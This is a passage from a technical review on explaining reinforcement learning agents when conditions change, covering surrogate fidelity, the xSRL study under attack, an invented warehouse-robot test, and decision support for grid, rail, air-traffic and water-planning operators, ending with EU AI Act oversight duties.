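Explanations can become less faithful when conditions change. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network on Californian housing data from the middle 80 per cent of the income range, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. The surrogate's R² was about 0.65 in areas within that range, but 0.289 in the poorest tenth. Eshbaugh attributes the fall to the network behaving less linearly there. Part of the fall could also come from using R², which measures error relative to the variation in the network's predictions, because that variation may be smaller in a narrow band of incomes.

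In the richest tenth, the surrogate's R² stayed at about 0.65 while the network's typical error rose from 0.52 to 0.93. The explanation was as faithful to the network as before, but the network had become much worse at predicting prices. The surrogate's predictions there were slightly better than the network's. An operator who took steady fidelity as a sign that the network was still predicting prices well would have been wrong, as would one who trusted the robot's estimate for a wet ramp.

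Explanations of a network's internal activations can degrade too. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested this by gradually moving the inputs of a small artificial network away from its training data. An explainer fitted to the original activations became steadily less faithful, while one that adapted to the new inputs stayed almost as faithful as before. The house-price and activation experiments both tested explanations under a real shift, but neither involved an agent.

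### What xSRL's scores measure

*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports fidelity scores for an agent before and during an attack. For a trained policy, the method learns two value estimates, Q_task for future task reward and Q_risk for future penalties for breaking safety rules. It then groups similar states and draws them as a graph. Each node is a group labelled with its average task value and risk, and each arrow is an action labelled with the probability of reaching the next group. An operator can use the graph to see where the agent is heading through dangerous states toward a high reward.

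The separation is useful, but Q_risk was not used to train the policy, so it can predict danger correctly without being the reason the agent turned away. In reward decomposition, by contrast, the agent acts on the sum of the component values.

The test agent steers past obstacles towards a goal. During the attack, an adversary chose the action in half of the risky states. Shefin and colleagues ran about 2,000 time steps per agent and averaged the scores over five graphs.

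| Measure (%) | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that match the graph's prediction | 63.4 | 42.8 |
| Error in task value | 30.4 | 39.2 |
| Error in risk | 44.5 | 43.1 |

Shefin and colleagues built a new graph from runs under attack and used it to predict the attacked agent's behaviour. The fall in score from 63.4 to 42.8 per cent shows that a new graph fits less well when control alternates between two different policies. It does not measure whether the old explanation still held. To test that, they would have had to use the first graph to predict the agent's behaviour under attack.

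The scores are also hard to judge without a baseline, such as always predicting the agent's most common action. Agents that the researchers patched to make them safer matched their graphs only 32 to 34 per cent of the time, less often than the attacked agent. The paper's introduction says the error in risk stayed below 33.5 per cent even under attack, but this holds for only one of the three patches. For the other agents, the error was between 43 and 63 per cent.

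Shefin and colleagues also tested the explanations on 270 people, who watched videos of the agent and then answered questions about what it would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely. With xSRL's graphs, people answered correctly 77.4 per cent of the time for patched agents and 60.4 per cent for attacked agents without a patch. With an older version of the graph, which lacked the task and risk values, accuracy was the same for the attacked agents and slightly lower for the patched ones, at 73.7 per cent. Nobody answered using the videos alone, so the study doesn't show how much any of the graphs helped.

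Another weakness of these prediction tests is that the predictor, whether a person or a language model (as in the evaluation of FAX), can be right for the wrong reason. A test can show which of several rival explanations is better only if they predict different actions in the situation tested, and the same is true of rival hypotheses about an agent's objectives.

### A worked test

A test after a change should therefore settle the explanation before running the agent in the new conditions, then compare the explanation's predictions with those of a simple baseline. The baseline can be based on the "persistence" predictor in *DreamTest*, which assumes the state will stay the same. The equivalent for an agent's choices is to predict that the agent will act as before. The numbers below are invented.

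The warehouse robot has a frozen policy that always makes the same choice on the same input. An engineer selects 200 recorded trips on which it took the dry ramp, and writes down three explanations as rules that give a route for any trip:

- The battery rule: it takes the ramp unless its battery is less than a third full.
- The dark-patch rule: it takes the ramp unless the camera image shows a dark patch there.
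- The slippery-floor rule: it takes the ramp unless the ramp is slippery.

When the ramp is dry, the battery rule correctly predicts the robot's route on 196 of the 200 trips (98 per cent). Then a leak leaves dark oil on the ramp, which the camera detects only in some lighting. The engineer repeats every trip with the same load, battery charge and starting point, but stops the robot once it has chosen a route so that it never drives on the oil. The robot chooses the ramp 180 times and the corridor 20 times. The table shows how many of these choices each rule predicted. The last column shows the average of each rule's success rates before and after the leak.

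| Prediction | Unchanged trips (180) | Changed trips (20) | All trips (200) | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It will act as before | 180 | 0 | 180 (90%) | 50% |
| Battery rule | 178 | 2 | 180 (90%) | 54% |
| Dark-patch rule | 168 | 14 | 182 (91%) | 82% |
| Slippery-floor rule | 0 | 20 | 20 (10%) | 50% |

The battery rule still agrees with the robot 90 per cent of the time, but so does the assumption that nothing has changed. On the 20 trips where the robot did something new, the rule was right only twice. Both correct predictions were accidents, since they came from the four trips where the rule had wrongly predicted the corridor before the leak.

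The dark-patch rule is only one point better than the battery rule on overall agreement. On the changed trips, it was right 70 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 48 to 85 per cent. The battery rule's interval was 3 to 30 per cent. Both intervals assume that the trips are independent, so they are too narrow if most of the changes happened on one dim afternoon.

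The slippery-floor rule predicted every switch to the corridor because it predicted the corridor every time, so the engineer also needs the unchanged trips to test it. The robot chose an oily ramp 180 times, which is strong evidence against the rule.

If the policy is partly random, the engineer should first repeat the trips on the dry ramp to learn how many choices change even when conditions don't. If an explanation sometimes gives no answer, as RAISE did in more than a third of states, the report should include how often this happens, since a method could otherwise improve its score by giving no answer in hard cases. If the robot never changes its route, the baseline scores 100 per cent and no explanation can score higher, though a rule that predicted a change can still score lower.

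The test measures how well each rule describes the robot, not the floor, so the dark-patch rule would score just as well if the patch were harmless paint. To learn whether the robot's expectations are right, the engineer would have to measure how slippery the ramp is.

The engineer can also look into the 18 trips where the dark-patch rule was wrong. On 12 of them the camera image showed a patch but the robot took the ramp, and on the other six it switched to the corridor with no patch in view. The engineer could start with the images from those six trips, because something in them changed the robot's choice and none of the three rules identifies it.

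## What operators can do with an explanation

An engineer can replay 200 trips to find out which rule describes the warehouse robot's behavior. An operator handling a live fault may have only a few minutes, and needs different explanations as the event unfolds.

Much of the work on this problem concerns power grids. AI4REALNET, a European project that runs from October 2023 to March 2027, is developing AI assistants for power grids, railways and air traffic control. Its partners include TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and much of Germany. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) describes how an operator and an assistant might handle a sudden outage. The paper followed two sessions in which TenneT's operators thought aloud at work. The event below follows the same general order, but its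 details are invented.

### The alarm and the proposal

At 14:00 a transmission line fails. Its power shifts to a neighbouring line, which now carries 108 per cent of its rated load. The second line will heat up and sag, and at 14:15 automatic protection will disconnect it, which could overload other lines.

The operator first has to find out what happened. During outages, control systems can produce up to 200 alarm messages a minute, according to *Building smarter grids with AI*, a presentation on European projects. Only about 10 per cent of the 8.6 million past records it describes were relevant. At this point the operator needs a short account of what has changed in the grid before an explanation of the agent's reasons.

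The operator also needs to know whether the agent was trained on such conditions. An outage changes the transition dynamics, because the same switching action now sends power down different lines. The agent may have trained on simulated outages, but perhaps not on this one in today's wind. AINETUS, the open-source grid assistant that Bessa (2026) presented for AI4REALNET, combines reinforcement learning agents with a function designed to predict when an agent will fail. A warning from this function would give the operator reason to rely less on the agent's estimates, including those in its explanations.

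The agent then proposes splitting a busbar, which means regrouping the lines that meet at a substation so that power takes another path. Reward decomposition can show why the agent prefers this to doing nothing. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations* (Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini, 2025) describes agents that act every five minutes and whose reward has three components suited to this method: a constant for each step that the grid keeps running (weight 1.0), a term based on line loads and disconnections (0.5), and a penalty for costly changes to generators' output (0.5).

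An operator who saw a tall bar for line loads would know to look at the overloaded line. The cost bar would be harder to use because the researchers rescaled that component to between −1 and 0, so it is not in euros. They also chose the weights by trying different values, which may not match what a grid operator would pay to avoid an overload. Marzari and colleagues have not yet added explanations to their agents, but they plan to use counterfactuals.

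### Alternatives that expire

Every option has a last time to decide, which Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, define as the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. Suppose the assistant shows three options for the overloaded line:

| Option | Load afterwards | Cost | Time to take effect | Last time to decide |
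|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split one busbar (the agent's proposal) | 96% | None | 3 minutes | 14:12 |
| Reconfigure two substations | 88% | None, but more switching | 8 minutes | 14:07 |
| Change generators' output | 85% | €12,000 | 11 minutes | 14:04 |

The operator will next want to know what the proposal gives up, and a contrastive explanation shows this. Splitting one busbar saves €12,000 but leaves a margin of 4 per cent instead of 15. The operator has to see this by 14:04, because after that the most effective option is no longer available. RACCER's tree search, which took about three minutes per explanation on the bike-sharing task, would use up most of that time. In Koster and colleagues' scenario, the operator asks for a new search limited to one region and to less than five minutes. Even that could be too slow here, so before the operator starts another search, the assistant should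 show when each option expires.

The operator must then check whether the proposal would work. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes a demonstration in which an agent ranks its best switching actions and the operator tests them in a load-flow simulation, which calculates how much power each line would carry. If the simulated load on the line differs from what the agent's component values indicate, the operator has a specific reason to doubt the proposal. Koster and colleagues also have the operator check that the plan would still work if a second grid element were lost.

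### Accepting, changing or refusing

If a repair crew is working at the substation where the agent's plan splits the busbar, the operator can forbid switching there and ask for a new plan. Comparing the two plans shows what the restriction costs, for example €12,000 if the problem can now be solved only by adjusting the generators.

If an operator forbids an action, an optimiser can include that restriction in its calculation, but a trained agent may not be able to. A program could block the action and let the agent take the best one left. However, the agent's values for the remaining actions would still be based on being able to use the forbidden one later, so the explanation would describe a future that the operator has ruled out.

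An operator may refuse a plan altogether because of something the designers left out of the reward. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed operators proposed grid layouts and asked whether they would switch to them and, if not, why. The researchers turned the answers into constraints for future searches. A record of refusals can reveal missing objectives, though somebody has to separate lasting reasons from temporary ones such as ongoing repairs.

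### What GridOptions measured

TenneT already uses a tool, GridOptions, that shows operators several plans for switching the grid to prevent overloads over the next 24 hours. GridOptions is an optimiser, not a reinforcement learning agent, but its output resembles a set of trade-off strategies. It searches for plans that balance grid security against switching complexity and that differ in the actions they involve. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) argue that people are less likely to rely on a tool too much or too little when it gives evidence for and against several options than when it gives a single recommendation.

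The user study did not test that argument. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, worked with all eight senior operators who used GridOptions. Each completed 11 small tasks in the control room, such as finding an overload and a plan to relieve it. Four needed some help, but nobody failed a task. The average success score was 90 out of 100, and the average trust score was 69.

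Only three operators rated workload and usability, and the researchers had picked two of them for their excellent performance. Usability averaged 92 out of 100 and workload 0. The workload score suggests that the tasks were too easy to show how the tool would affect a busy operator. Unlike the later study of XRL-DINE, this study had no comparison group, so it does not show whether GridOptions improved decisions or reduced workload. Viebahn and colleagues also point out that the tool never gave poor advice during the test, so the test does not show whether operators would notice a bad plan.

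AI4REALNET plans broader tests. Its official report for the year to September 2025, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, describes 62 performance indicators, 12 scenarios and protocols for measuring workload and trust, but gives no results from operators. The railway work in Mussi and colleagues' paper is also a design. Dispatchers may have minutes to reschedule trains after an accident, or a few hours after a temporary obstruction. Delaying one train can hold up others far away, so an explanation of a local change would have to show its effects across the network.

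### Air traffic controllers as judges

Air traffic controllers have tools that predict flight paths and warn of conflicts, but *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that no system in operation makes the controllers' decisions. In the study, instructors grade two experimental agents on exercises from the course that trains new British controllers. Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote with experts, and Falcon optimises the paths of many aircraft together.

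In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while watching both agents direct simulated traffic. The display marked the aircraft each agent treated as relevant to its decision. It also showed the paths Falcon planned, whereas Hawk plans only its next instruction.

The marks helped controllers find mistakes. Hawk treated one aircraft as relevant because a faster one was behind it, but the controllers saw that the gap was closing at only 12 knots and judged Hawk too cautious. They found Falcon harder to follow because it showed plans for so many aircraft at once. Seeing how an agent worked did not always make them trust it, and one controller described becoming more negative each time an agent failed to deal with a pair of aircraft early. These findings are preliminary and come from comments, not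 from a measure of whether the display improved decisions, but they do show that experts can use an explanation to reject what an agent does.

Research on explaining reinforcement learning in this field is at an earlier stage. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) trained a DQN agent to steer one aircraft around a circular no-fly zone on a 40-by-40-mile map. They explained the agent using saliency, which here means how sensitive the highest action value is to each input. The zone's coordinates had the highest saliency when the aircraft was near the zone, and they interpreted this as attention to safety.

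The setup does not support that reading. The zone was always in the middle of the map, so the agent had no chance to learn what a different position would mean. It could avoid the zone using only the aircraft's position, and its sensitivity to the zone's coordinates could be left over from the network's random starting weights. Moving the zone would test this. The saliency also concerns the value of the best action, while a controller would probably ask about the difference between turning left and turning right, though no controllers took part in the study.

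### When there are months to decide

Planners considering a new reservoir or pipeline can study an explanation for months. Their difficulty is deep uncertainty, meaning they cannot agree on how likely different futures are. Reed and Lau (2025), in *Exploiting multi-objective reinforcement learning and explainable artificial intelligence*, study six water utilities in North Carolina that plan their investments together. An evolutionary algorithm searches for policies that respond to changing conditions and offer different trade-offs.

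Reed and Lau argue that a single average for each objective hides too much. For example, a plan can do well on average while one utility runs short of water in the 2040s. They therefore explain results separately for each utility, simulated future and period, using two methods. Shapley values, calculated over time, show which uncertain factors account for changes in a plan's robustness. A sensitivity analysis shows which state variables drive each utility's actions during periods of stress.

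Planners need to know both what causes failures and what the policy responds to. If demand growth accounts for most of a utility's failures but its policy responds mainly to reservoir levels, the policy may react too late. Planners with months available could add demand to what the policy observes, retrain it and compare the new trade-offs. They could also use the Shapley values to decide what to monitor after construction begins, as Reed and Lau suggest. Both analyses cover only simulated futures, and Reed and Lau do not report a test with planners.

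Grid operators also have more time when they plan ahead than during an outage, when they mainly need to know which plan will work now. Koster and colleagues propose that, a day before a possible overload, an operator should test the plans made for one weather forecast against another forecast. The explanation can then include which forecast each plan depends on.

### Clear explanations of wrong proposals

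An explanation can make people more willing to accept a wrong proposal. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people classify reviews and answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI system. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was correct, and did not make the human and AI together more accurate.

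Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) replied with *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, which reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. They argue that people ignore an explanation when checking it takes too much effort. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easier to check. The study by Sukkerd and colleagues fits this account, since seeing the alternatives and their costs helped people reject plans made for the wrong preferences.

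Another remedy is to make people think before they see or accept the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that such measures reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked the most effective designs least. A grid operator preparing for the next day could write a plan before seeing the tool's, but would hardly have time to do so with four minutes left. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest adding a way for operators to enter their own plans in GridOptions and compare them with its recommendations.

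These experiments used members of the public, and the AI systems were not reinforcement learning agents in changed conditions. An explanation of such an agent's choice may be easy to check but still mislead if the check relies on the same outdated information. Suppose that, in the grid example, a nearby line is out for maintenance but the control system still lists it as working. The agent predicts that splitting the busbar will reduce the load to 96 per cent. A load-flow simulation that uses the same list may give the same result, and the contrastive explanation's comparison of the options will be clear but wrong. The simulation can catch an error in what the agent learned, but the operator needs separate evidence, such as a current reading from the line or a call to the maintenance crew, to catch an error in the list.

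### Legal duties of oversight

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

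The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The list includes safety components in the supply of electricity and water, so an agent that protects lines from overload could fall under the earlier date. A tool that only helps to plan tomorrow's switching might not count as a safety component. Even where the duties apply, Mussi and colleagues consider it an open question how far people can oversee such systems in practice. An operator with four minutes and three options may not have time to work out whether to refuse a proposal, even with the authority to do so.
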